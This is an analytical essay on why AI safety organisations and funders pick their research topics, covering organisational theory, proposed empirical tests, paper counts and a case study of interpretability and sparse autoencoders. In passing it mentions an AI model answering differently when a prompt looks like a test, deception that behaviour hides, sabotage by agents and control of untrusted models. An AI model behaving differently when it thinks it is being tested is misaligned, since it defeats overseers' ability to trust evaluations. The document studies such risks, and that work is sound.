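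Anthropic says its work on data-centre security can conflict with commercial priorities, which suggests that it chose the work because of risk rather than money. But the work also protects its models from theft, and they are presumably among the company's most valuable assets. Tests for sabotage would be better evidence that risk guides its choices, especially if the company kept paying for them when no customer, regulator or journalist was asking about them.

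Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers should usually move on to problems that will remain. Companies also have their own reasons to pay for work that improves their products. An outside funder that takes neglectedness seriously should therefore put most of its money elsewhere. If philanthropists and governments favoured the same topics as the companies, without evidence that those topics still lacked money, imitation would explain their choices better than risk would.

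## The view that starting from a method is good research practice

Critics such as Charbel-Raphaël think researchers go wrong when they pick a method first and find a risk for it afterwards. Others, including James March, who co-wrote the garbage can article, accept that this happens often and believe that much good research starts this way.

### Finding goals by acting

In his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, March questioned three beliefs that he thought modern societies take on faith. The first is that people start with goals, choose accordingly, and can explain what they did only by referring to those goals. The second is that people should act consistently with their beliefs and roles. The third is that they should decide by predicting the effects of each option rather than by intuition, tradition or faith.

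March disputed the first belief, arguing that people discover some of their goals by acting. Imagine a researcher who takes a small neural network apart out of curiosity and notices that it represents facts that never appear in its output. She may come to care about whether models represent information that their outputs conceal, a goal she would not have listed beforehand. An organisation that requires a goal before it funds any work would have turned her down.

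March wanted to keep analysis. Ocasio, Rhee and Boynton (2020) conclude in *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* that the common theme of his career was the need for both "procedural rationality" and "sensible foolishness".

His argument applies to some goals in AI safety better than others. People don't need to experiment to learn that they want to avoid a catastrophe. But researchers still disagree about what would count as an aligned model, or as understanding a model, and they might well find out what they want from a method by using it.

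March (2013) went further in *In praise of beauty*, claiming that the ideas that transform how people think about practical problems rarely come from focusing directly on those problems. His example was the garbage can model, which he and his colleagues had taken up playfully. He also sometimes called a textbook on probability theory the most important management book published in his lifetime, although it seems to have nothing to do with management.

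March conceded that the single-minded pursuit of relevance is essential for effectiveness in work such as building railways. Some safety work, such as securing a data centre, is similar. For other work, his evidence is his own reading of the history of organisation studies. He named many beautiful ideas that proved useful but did not count the ones that nobody used.

Case studies have the same limitation. Casalini, Fioretti and Pyka (2016), in *Playfulness, ideology and the technology of foolishness*, applied March's idea to a small firm creating a new market niche. *“Fools” with Impossible Goals* (2021) applied it to organisations that take on very large social problems. Cases like these can illustrate how foolishness might help, but they can't show how often it does.

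### Needs and solutions found together

In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He told his wife that luggage needed the same thing. Back at work, he took the casters off a wardrobe trunk and fixed them to a suitcase.

von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs**”*, use this story to argue that people often discover a need and its solution together. Sadow had not first defined a problem and then searched for an answer. He saw a possible pair and tested it. A pair is viable if the benefit of meeting the need is at least as large as the cost of the solution.

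On this account, defining a problem first takes effort and rules out some solutions before anyone has considered them. If a firm asks for a cheaper way to make a chemical, people are unlikely to suggest a production process that doesn't need the chemical. Similarly, an AI company that asks how to detect sabotage by an agent with access to its training systems may overlook the option of removing that access.

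This does not quite defend the garbage can model because, as von Hippel and von Krogh point out, problems and solutions in that 1972 model take shape before they meet. The chemistry team in the invented example, which offered its tests to a worried minister, was matching a finished product to somebody else's problem. It would have found a need–solution pair if, while running those tests, it had noticed that the AI model answered differently when a prompt looked like a test, and realised that comparing the two kinds of answer could expose a danger nobody had asked about.

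von Hippel and von Krogh admit that they have no evidence beyond illustrative examples. Stock-Homburg and colleagues (2020), in *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals*, later studied the process among ordinary people solving everyday problems. Such people can usually tell quickly whether a solution works. Sadow pulled his suitcase and it rolled. Someone who thinks a method will detect deception in a much more capable future model has no such model to try it on.

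Sadow's job probably helped him see the use of wheels, but expertise can also make new uses harder to spot. Psychologists have found that people who know an object's usual purpose struggle to think of another use for it, so specialists in a method may be poor judges of what else it could do.

Von Hippel and von Krogh expect the search for need-solution pairs to work well when needs are complex and many different pairs could be viable. When technical limits, organisational limits or lack of time leave only a few viable pairs, they think it may be more efficient to define the problem first. Safety research has complex needs, but it may also be short of time.

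### When disorder helps the search

Scott Ganz has studied when a disorderly organisation might make better choices than an orderly one. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* starts from the puzzle that American lawmaking achieved a great deal in the chaotic 1960s and 1970s but little under more hierarchical control in the early 2000s. The paper compares decentralised decisions with those of a benevolent dictator. It finds that decentralised decisions produce a useful mixture of exploring new options and exploiting known ones when uncertainty is "rugged", the decision-makers are only modestly polarised, and participation is fluid.

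Uncertainty is rugged when good options are scattered among bad ones. Suppose six neighbouring policies would produce results worth 3, 5, 4, 2, 7 and 9. A planner who starts at the first and accepts only improvements will move to the policy worth 5 and stop, because the next one is worse. A committee whose members change might move through the policies worth 4 and 2, because a different majority prefers each one, and eventually reach the policy worth 9.

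Ganz (2024), in *Conflict, Chaos, and the Art of Institutional Design*, developed the idea in an agent-based model. He found that disorder can help when an organisation judges nearby alternatives one after another and its members do not disagree too strongly about what they want. In an earlier draft, he reported that disorder helped in the short and long term, but that performance suffered in the medium term because conflict slowed progress towards the nearest good option.

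Safety research meets these conditions only in part. The uncertainty is probably rugged, since researchers have often been wrong about which methods would work. There is little evidence of fluid participation. Many organisations choose separately, but a large share of the nonprofits seek money from the same funder. Disagreement also seems more than modest, since safety leaders' estimates of existential risk differ widely, although nearly all of them want to reduce it.

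A more serious difficulty is that safety researchers often cannot tell how much a method reduces risk. The committee benefits from drifting only if its members can tell that 9 is better than 5 and then stay at 9. Safety researchers might drift past the best option without noticing.

Weak performance in the medium term is also a concern. Periods in a simulation do not correspond to years, so nobody can say when the medium term would be for a safety organisation. But if dangerous systems arrived during it, the organisation would have gone through the disorder without getting the long-term benefit. It might also have no chance to recover, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law and keep searching.

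Levine defends disorder for a different reason. He argues that a programme's success usually depends on the people who carry it out, so an organisation needs committed advocates for a range of plausible ideas. He doesn't mind if these advocates keep changing their reasons. Advocates of federal money for urban public transport in the United States first said it would reduce traffic, then pollution, then dependence on foreign oil. For Levine, the important question was whether the government should fund public transport, and it was good to have that option available.

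He relies on listeners being fairly good at judging other people's rationalisations, and he wants advocates to be accountable for making their ideas work. City officials can count bus passengers to see whether an idea worked, but a funder who is told that interpretability will detect deception, and a year later that it will prevent misuse, has much less to check. The advocate's commitment is also weaker evidence in a field where people can be committed for years without finding out whether they were right.

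### The argument about breakthroughs

In December 2025, after slow progress, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and urged other researchers to choose projects for their likely impact. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces benefits within ten years leads people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

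He wrote, in what he called a provocative version of this claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He also complained that whole areas of AI safety aim only at marginal improvements and no longer try to understand intelligence well enough to solve misalignment. He said he had other work in mind more than the DeepMind team's.

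One commenter replied that some people do believe that marginal work can substantially reduce risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world comes about that way. Another did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and wrote that fundamental research might reduce the risk further or might waste a great deal of time.

Both sides can be right about history, since most progress could be incremental even if most of the largest advances were unplanned. A funder would also need to know how many curious researchers it takes to produce one breakthrough, which can't be worked out from either claim.

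Newton and Darwin are also better examples of curiosity than of loyalty to a method. Darwin wanted to know where species came from, and used breeding records, fossils and barnacles to find out. Someone who is curious about a question can drop a tool that fails to answer it. Ngo's argument therefore supports funding people who have no theory of change, but gives less support to a team that changes its question so that it can keep using its tool.

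Christopher Potts also defends the tools. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that he wants the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way". He points out that people dismissed theoretical physics, number theory and information theory as obscure until the atomic bomb, encryption and digital communication showed their uses, and he gives neural networks as a fourth example.

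The list leaves out subjects that stayed irrelevant, and some of its successes took a very long time. RSA encryption, invented in the 1970s, relies on a theorem that Euler proved in the eighteenth century. The atomic bomb and neural networks are also awkward examples for safety research, since each created a new danger. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point, asking whether curiosity hadn't mainly driven AI progress until commercial motives took over. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it began pursuing measurable results with larger models. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

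The DeepMind team had expected the objection about breakthroughs. It accepted that undirected research might produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should ideally do it, though team members disagreed about how much to prioritise it. But the team expected there to be too much curiosity-driven research relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. It therefore wanted researchers at the margin to move towards practical work.

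This answer depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team conceded it found hard to tell. Enjoyment is not purely a bias, because, as the team noted, people are often much more productive when they are excited about their work. The team also praised a group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that follows its curiosity until it understands some odd behaviour and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. It thought that few of its readers could copy this approach.

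### Exploring or exploiting

The DeepMind team described the dispute as a trade-off between exploiting what already seems to work and exploring for something better. The right balance depends on how soon the risk will arrive, how often new methods prove useful, and how much would be lost by waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. A team must choose between two projects before a dangerous AI system arrives. The direct project takes a year and has a 50% chance of preventing 10 units of harm, so its expected value is 5. The exploratory project spends two years building a new way to study models. In each year after that, it has a 10% chance of finding a use that prevents 40 units of harm. If the system arrives after *T* years, where *T* is at least 2, the exploratory project has an expected value of

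40 × (1 − 0.9^(*T* − 2)).

The part in brackets is the chance that the method finds a use in time. Waiting may also have a drawback, because the direct project might prevent smaller harms before the dangerous system arrives. The third column of the table adds one unit a year for these smaller harms.

| Years until the system arrives | Direct project | Direct project, with smaller harms | Exploratory project |
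|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 22.8 |

Without the smaller harms, the direct project is better if the team has three years, and the exploratory one is better if it has four. With them, the team needs at least five years for exploring to be better. If the direct project prevented two units of smaller harm a year, exploring would never be better. A lower chance of finding a use also favours the direct project. If that chance were 5% a year and there were no smaller harms, the team would need five years instead of four for exploring to be better.

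Exploring can be worth more than the direct project even if the team believes the risk is probably close. Suppose the team thinks there is a 75% chance that the system arrives in two years and a 25% chance that it arrives in ten. Leaving out the smaller harms, exploring is worth 0.25 × 22.8 = 5.7, slightly more than the direct project. So it is consistent for Resolution's founders to warn that AI far beyond human ability may be only a few years away and still fund mathematical theory.

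The example also assumes that the team has only one good direct project. If it could finish a new project worth 5 units every year, direct work would be ahead no matter how long the system took to arrive. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and his critics is about this assumption. People who think marginal projects cannot solve misalignment will expect their value to run out quickly and may favour exploring even if time is short, while those who think such projects can keep reducing the risk will want strong evidence before giving them up for a method with no known use.

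A field can do both kinds of work. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. In August 2025 he could not point to a case where interpretability had clearly made AI safer. He saw that as a reason to produce more concrete results, but also for the field to "diversify away from AI safety". A university department can follow that advice, but a safety funder that did so would be funding good science with money it had set aside to reduce a risk.

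## Which observations would tell the views apart

A single grant rarely shows why a funder made it. An institute that pays an interpretability team to look for deception may have started from the danger of deception, from the team it already employed, or from its minister's wish to announce something. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of many decisions, with dates for what came before each one.

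### What each view predicts

| What to observe | Method-led choice | Risk-led choice | Interest-led choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed when an agenda changes | The method, while the stated problem changes | The problem, while the method changes | Neither reliably, since both follow what funders, customers or regulators want |
| When the rationale appears | After people have started using the method | Before anyone chooses the method | Around the time of a funding call, a new mandate or a rival's announcement |
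| What agendas shift with | Staff arriving and leaving | New evidence about a risk | Money, mandates and the choices of similar organisations |
| How often decisions leave the named problem unsolved | Usually, and people seldom come back to it on purpose | Less often, and people come back to it | Often, once the sponsor is satisfied |

People who think starting from a method is good practice also expect methods to stay fixed and rationales to come late. Unlike the critics, they expect some of these methods to eventually solve problems nobody had in mind at the start.

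The prediction about unsolved problems is the hardest to use, because difficult problems tend to stay unsolved however people choose their work. Small samples make the prediction even harder to test. In the laboratory experiment by Knudsen and colleagues, the share of decisions made by flight or oversight ranged from 0 to 100% across individual rounds, so the share in an organisation's last half-dozen decisions could be almost anything.

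Checking what happened to the problem afterwards is more informative. Fioretti and Lomi count it as flight when people postpone a problem or pass it to a colleague, and both usually appear in the minutes. If a risk-led organisation postpones a problem until June, we should expect someone to raise it again then.

### Records that could supply the evidence

Dated agendas show what an organisation planned to work on, if someone kept the old versions. Anthropic is unusual in keeping a public archive of its former goals, but five goals are too few for a statistical test.

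Grant texts describe both a problem and a method. The rejected applications may be the most useful, since they show what else the funder could have supported. Outsiders could not easily compare them with the successful ones, but UK AISI could do so for the Alignment Project and find out whether the severity of the risk or the strength of the team better predicted which applications were funded.

A paper's introduction gives a reason for the work at a known date, but researchers often write the introduction last, so they may have settled on that reason after doing the work. A series of papers by one team is therefore better evidence than a single paper. If five papers use the same technique and name four different dangers, the team probably chose the projects to suit the technique.

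Staff records show when people with particular skills arrived, and author lists can partly replace those records. Incident dates show when new evidence about a risk became available. These dates are especially valuable because an organisation seldom controls them, whereas it can choose when to publish an agenda.

Researchers can already get some of this information from papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the terms that AI safety and AI ethics papers use for risks and methods. Terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks appeared only in the safety papers, as did most interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders. Tracking such terms through each team's papers in date order could show whether the risks or the methods changed first.

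### A worked test

Suppose a researcher follows 24 safety teams that each change their agenda once. Assistants label each team's method and problem before and after the change. They find that 18 teams kept their method and took up a new problem, while 6 kept their problem and took up a new method. These numbers are invented.

The result looks like strong support for the method-led view. If each team had tossed a coin to decide what to keep, the chance of at least 18 keeping their method would be about 1%.

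However, a coin toss is the wrong baseline, because the results also depend on how the assistants defined their labels. If they used a few broad labels for methods, such as "interpretability", and many narrow ones for problems, such as "theft of models by insiders", a team could change its technique substantially and still count as keeping its method.

A shuffled baseline corrects for this. The researcher leaves each team's old agenda in place, assigns the 24 new agendas to the teams at random, and counts how many teams now appear to have kept their method or their problem. A computer repeats this a few thousand times and averages the counts.

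If 4 method labels are equally common, a random new agenda has a 1 in 4 chance of matching a team's old method, so shuffling the new agendas among 24 teams gives an average of 24 ÷ 4 = 6 matches. With 12 equally common problem labels, the average number of matches on problem is 24 ÷ 12 = 2.

| Labels | Keep the method: shuffled average | Keep the method: observed | Keep the problem: shuffled average | Keep the problem: observed |
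|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for methods, 8 for problems | 3 | 18 (6 times as many) | 3 | 6 (twice as many) |
| 4 for methods, 12 for problems | 6 | 18 (3 times as many) | 2 | 6 (3 times as many) |

With eight labels of each kind, teams held on to their methods much more than to their problems. With 4 method labels and 12 problem labels, the same counts show no difference, because 18 for methods and 6 for problems are each three times their baseline. The researcher should therefore fix the labels before looking at the results and check whether the conclusion holds with a different set.

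### Why specialists give the same ratio

Even clear evidence that teams keep their methods when they change problems would not settle which view is right. An organisation that chooses work by risk, but leaves its specialists where they work best, would show the same pattern.

Such an organisation differs from a method-led one in whether its effort follows changes in assessed risk. Suppose two companies each have 20 interpretability researchers and 10 security engineers, and new evidence doubles the assessed risk that somebody will steal their models. Both interpretability teams keep their tools and begin to study how to detect a stolen model, so counting agenda changes would not distinguish the companies. A year later, one company still has 20 researchers and 10 engineers. The other has hired 8 more engineers, raising security's share of its staff from 33% to 47%, so only this company has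 moved its effort towards the risk.

One such case could be a coincidence, so a proper test would cover many organisations and risks. It could estimate an equation such as

change in effort = *a* × change in assessed risk + *b* × change in available specialists + *c* × change in money and mandates + other causes.

If the three changes are on comparable scales and happen before the change in effort, a large *a* supports the risk-led view, a large *b* the method-led view and a large *c* the interest-led view. The test should also include risks that turned out to be smaller than people feared, because an organisation that adds staff when a risk rises but never reassigns them when it falls may only be using risk to justify growth.

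Estimating *a* and *c* separately would be difficult, because a serious incident usually raises both the assessed risk and the political pressure. When the British government promised its institute more money after security incidents, for example, either the danger or the publicity could explain the timing. The most useful cases would be those in which only one of the two rose, such as a worrying test result that companies shared privately, or a public scare that specialists soon dismissed.

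Risk ratings should also come from outside the organisation, because a company that rates its own risks can raise the rating of whatever it already wants to study. A panel like the one that rated 24 AI risks in 2025 could supply these ratings if it repeated the exercise every year.

### How researchers have tested the model in real organisations

Critics have called the verbal theory too vague to test, and its early case studies partly support that criticism. According to Giesecke, whose study is discussed below, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that many of these cases could just as easily illustrate political bargaining, in which people with firm but conflicting goals negotiate and form coalitions until they can accept an outcome. Political bargaining is close to the interest-led view, so anyone who studies AI safety organisations will also have difficulty telling that view from the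 garbage can model.

*Recognizing Multiple Decision-making Models* (Giesecke, 1993) applied both models to a single decision. A university committee spent a year and a half designing a new governance system for librarians, and the main dispute was whether the librarians should keep tenure. Giesecke, a member of the library's faculty, watched the process from inside, interviewed participants during and after it, and checked their memories against minutes and other documents. She looked mainly at whether people's goals stayed consistent and whether they took account of one another's moves, as bargainers do.

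She found both kinds of behaviour. The administration wanted to end tenure, a minority of librarians wanted to keep it, and neither side changed its position. Most of the other librarians were less consistent, and each survey by their representatives gave a different result. Some argued passionately, left for other projects, and returned near the end to raise their old concerns as if the discussion had not moved on. Meetings strayed into appraisal forms and affirmative action rules. Eventually most librarians accepted multi-year contracts without much debate.

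This was one decision, seen by one observer who knew the people involved, so it cannot show how common such processes are. But it shows why outcomes alone are poor evidence. The most powerful group got what it wanted, which fits bargaining, although most participants behaved as the garbage can model describes. A similar study of a safety funder would need to track each person's position from meeting to meeting. It could start with two of the questions Giesecke suggests to managers: whether solutions appear on the agenda before anyone has discussed the problem, and whether people who call a meeting important fail to attend.

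*Organized Anarchies and the Network Dynamics of Decision Opportunities* (Lomi, Conaldi and Tonellato, 2015) draws on much fuller records. It follows an open-source software project through a complete release cycle, during which 135 contributors dealt with 719 bugs. The contributors were volunteers who came and went, and no hierarchy decided who could work on what. The researchers modelled how the network linking contributors to bugs changed, and found stable local patterns that grew out of the contributors' separate decisions and in turn helped to sustain the work. An organisation with fluid participation can therefore match people to problems in an orderly way without anyone planning it.

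This study uses contributors to represent solutions, so it cannot show whether they chose a technique to suit the bug or looked for bugs that suited their favourite technique. It would be just as hard to tell in AI safety, where specialists usually arrive with their own methods. Most safety organisations also can't check their work as easily as programmers, who can usually tell whether they have fixed a bug.

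A third approach is to ask people directly. Takahashi (2023), in *On the "yarisugoshi" phenomenon*, reviews three decades of questionnaires designed to detect the conditions for decisions by flight. The Japanese word means roughly letting a task go past without doing it. Businesspeople at first denied that this happened, but the surveys found that about half of all people had experienced it, and that it was more common when workloads rose. This fits the garbage can model, in which load encourages flight. But the behaviour does not show whether solutions came before problems, and Takahashi thinks it is interesting even if it has nothing to do with the model. The businesspeople's denials are also a reason not to rely on what the heads of safety teams say about how they choose their work.

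### A comparable measurement from genetics

Biologists have come closer to measuring whether ease or importance directs research. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked why researchers publish a great deal on some human genes and almost nothing on others. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its product that cells make. They trained a statistical model on 90% of 12,948 genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each of the remaining genes.

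The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64. Just 15 features gave nearly the same accuracy, and biologists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. History also mattered, since the 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Stoeger and colleagues then predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene, which makes it possible to compare ease and importance directly.

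| Information used for the prediction | Correlation with actual funding |
|---|---|
| The gene's features, and when researchers first described related genes in other species | 0.70 |
| Known links between the gene and diseases | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.73 |

Once the model included a gene's features and history, adding information about disease improved its predictions very little. The method-led view would predict roughly the same pattern in AI safety. Importance did have some influence on which genes were studied. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention.

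These correlations do not prove that ease caused the attention. A gene active in many tissues may be both easier to study and more important, so the features may partly measure importance. Known links to disease are also an imperfect measure, because a gene has to be studied before its links are known.

A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), looked for the stage at which researchers drop neglected genes. It examined experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, researchers found 18,295 genes whose activity changed but named only 161 of them in titles and abstracts. Those 161 were already much better studied than the rest. Researchers dropped the neglected genes when they wrote up the results, after the experiments had detected them.

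Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations, so fear of having less impact would be a poor reason to avoid those genes. For large-scale experiments, however, Richardson and colleagues found no clear effect either way. They also tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed, and 33 were associated with which genes appeared in titles and abstracts. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a catalogue offered a ready-made plasmid, a piece of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene. Such tools may attract research, but Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest that groups make them for genes they already study.

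A similar study of AI safety would compare two predictions of where effort goes, one based only on expert ratings of each risk and the other only on measures of ease, such as the number of existing datasets, tests and trained specialists. To find the stage at which people drop risks, a researcher could compare the dangers an organisation recorded in its own tests and incident reports with those that later received a project. If staff kept recording a danger and nobody funded work on it, a better risk assessment would not help, because the organisation already knew about the danger.

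Genetics has a fairly complete list of genes, but nobody has a complete list of AI risks. A study that started from known risks would miss the ones researchers have never thought of, which may be the most neglected.

### What companies published and what experts ranked highest

In AI safety, researchers have so far mostly counted papers by topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. It places each paper in the single category that fits best. The count is now dated, but it shows what the leading companies were publishing before experts ranked the alternatives.

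That ranking came from the same organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For its *Expert Survey*, experts rated the importance and tractability of research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

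The categories in the two studies differ, so this comparison is approximate. The survey's scores are out of 25.

| Type of work | Share of company papers, 2022–24 | Closest areas in the expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 39% | Training a model to imitate a person assisted by weaker models: 12.9, outside the top 15 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Understanding how models reason, and validating interpretability methods: 17.5 each, 12th and 13th |
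| Safety evaluations | 11% | Tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons: 20.2, 2nd. Tests of hacking ability: 19.1, 5th |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | Measurement and testing: 18.4, 7th. Security: 18.3, 8th |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0% | Control of untrusted models: 17.0, 15th |

Companies published most on human feedback, although experts gave the closest matching area a fairly low score. They published nothing on the safety of interacting systems, which experts ranked highly. Only about a ninth of the papers were on evaluations, which held several of the top places in the experts' ranking. The companies may have chosen their work for reasons other than risk.

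But sensible choices could have produced the same gap. The experts in the survey rated what an additional $10 million would achieve. If companies had already done the most useful work on human feedback, experts should rate further spending on it lower and favour areas where little work had been done. The papers also predate the survey, and opinion may have changed in between.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort. A company may report its tests of dangerous capabilities in a system card rather than a paper, and keep its security work secret so that attackers cannot learn from it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished research may be a significant limitation. Even with perfect data on effort, one company's neglect of a topic could be reasonable if universities or nonprofits were better placed to study it.

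The expert scores are not very reliable either. Many areas had only a handful of ratings, and only about a tenth of the 515 researchers the institute invited took part. It mainly invited people who had written notable papers in each area, and it asked respondents to rate areas they knew. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable, perhaps because safety research offers many good opportunities, or perhaps because specialists favor their own subjects. The survey was anonymous, so the institute could not check for this bias.

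For the same reason, a close match between the ranking and the papers would not prove that risk had guided the companies. Authors might have given high ratings to the work they were already doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by researchers from universities, companies and other bodies, has a similar weakness as a benchmark. Its organisers started with research proposals from existing reports and revised the text over several rounds of comments. This is a good way to find out what researchers agree on, but the resulting priorities are not independent of the methods they already use.

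The paper count also mixes methods with problems. Its categories include mechanistic interpretability, which is a method, and power-seeking tendencies, which are a problem. A paper that used interpretability to study power-seeking had to go into one category or the other. The count therefore cannot show whether a team that changed its agenda kept its method or its problem.

### More recent counts

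Larger counts have found other gaps but have not established what caused them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to help select and classify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

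Strauss and colleagues blame business incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm from its own products. But universities have no such products to protect, and their share was only 6%. Commercial pressure can explain both figures only if it also affects academics, for example through funding, jobs or control of the data. Strauss and colleagues also note that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use deployed models. That would limit which methods academics could apply, so it supports the method-led view as much as the interest-led one.

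*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for terms connected with different harms. In 2025, more than 2,000 of about 18,000 papers concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to thinking or mental health. The search found no papers on people losing skills because they rely on AI. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but probably not enough to close a gap this large.

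Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes of the pattern. Three fit the interest-led view: companies must obey existing regulations, they want products that customers trust, and academics follow the industry's lead. The other two fit the method-led view, since some harms are easier to identify in a model's output, and researchers can make quick progress where they already have labelled data. They say the list rests heavily on their own perceptions. Their count could not show which of these causes were at work, because a neglected harm may lack a regulator, a paying customer and a dataset all at once.

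Work on interacting AI systems may be neglected outside the laboratories too. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies, most of which are not AI developers, respond to AI risks. In one group of 53 companies, 49% were responding to discrimination but only 2% to risks from interacting systems. Yet experts assigned AI developers somewhat more responsibility for risks from interacting systems (an average rating of 4.6) than for discrimination (4.1). Legal duties could explain much of the difference in companies' responses, because many countries have had laws against discrimination for decades. Companies have also had longer to learn how to test for discrimination, which could explain much of it too.

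A forecast by Delaney and colleagues allows a sharper test than any of these snapshots. In 2024 they considered how each type of safety research might affect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that three neglected areas would probably progress slowly without outside support: the safety of interacting systems, systems that are safe by design, and small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour that researchers can use to test remedies. Someone could repeat the count for later years, labelling methods and problems separately. If companies have greatly increased their work in these areas without new outside money, regulation or commercial demand, the interest-led view's prediction was wrong. Staff records and the dates of new evidence about these dangers would then help show whether the increase followed the arrival of specialists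 or a change in the assessed risk.

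## Test case: interpretability research

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of why they changed direction. Outsiders can use these to trace how one method was applied to several problems and compare that history with the models' predictions. Each team wrote its account after making the change, so the dates of outside events matter as much as the reasons given.

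### From neurons to features

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Anthropic researchers noted that developers and users were still discovering harmful behaviour in large models years after training. They proposed to reverse-engineer the models' computations, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes this reasoning in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

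The research is older than this statement. Amodei recounted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how Olah started it at Google and continued it at OpenAI. Until 2020 researchers mostly studied image models, where they found neurons with recognisable functions, such as one that detected cars partly by the wheels underneath. When Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they took the research with them and applied it to language models, so the people and the method came before the organisation, as they did at Resolution.

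Most neurons in language models turned out to respond to unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Superposition held back interpretability research until Anthropic and others found that sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, could pick out cleaner concepts.

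These researchers applied an old solution to a new problem, but they did so because they were stuck and needed a tool. On the method-led view, we would expect them to have started with the tool and searched for a use. The problem was also an obstacle in their own research, not a danger from AI, so solving it did not by itself make any model safer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of features. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

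*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* gives the strength of each feature, each column of *D* is the pattern of activations belonging to one feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to reconstruct *x*. There are usually many more features than neurons. In a common version, training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

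The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the use of features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

For example, a layer might have two neurons, and its autoencoder three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly with the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or with only the third at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the first option gives a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that this feature matches a concept the model uses, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

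A person or another AI model names a feature by reading the passages in which it is active. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

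Amodei listed many uses for such tools. They might reveal deception that a model's behaviour would hide, help developers block all jailbreaks systematically, and show what dangerous knowledge a model has. He also mentioned mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain, as well as biology and whether AI systems are sentient. He conceded that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value. Anthropic had begun to test the tools by having one team plant a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability.

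He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models, and expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### What Google DeepMind measured

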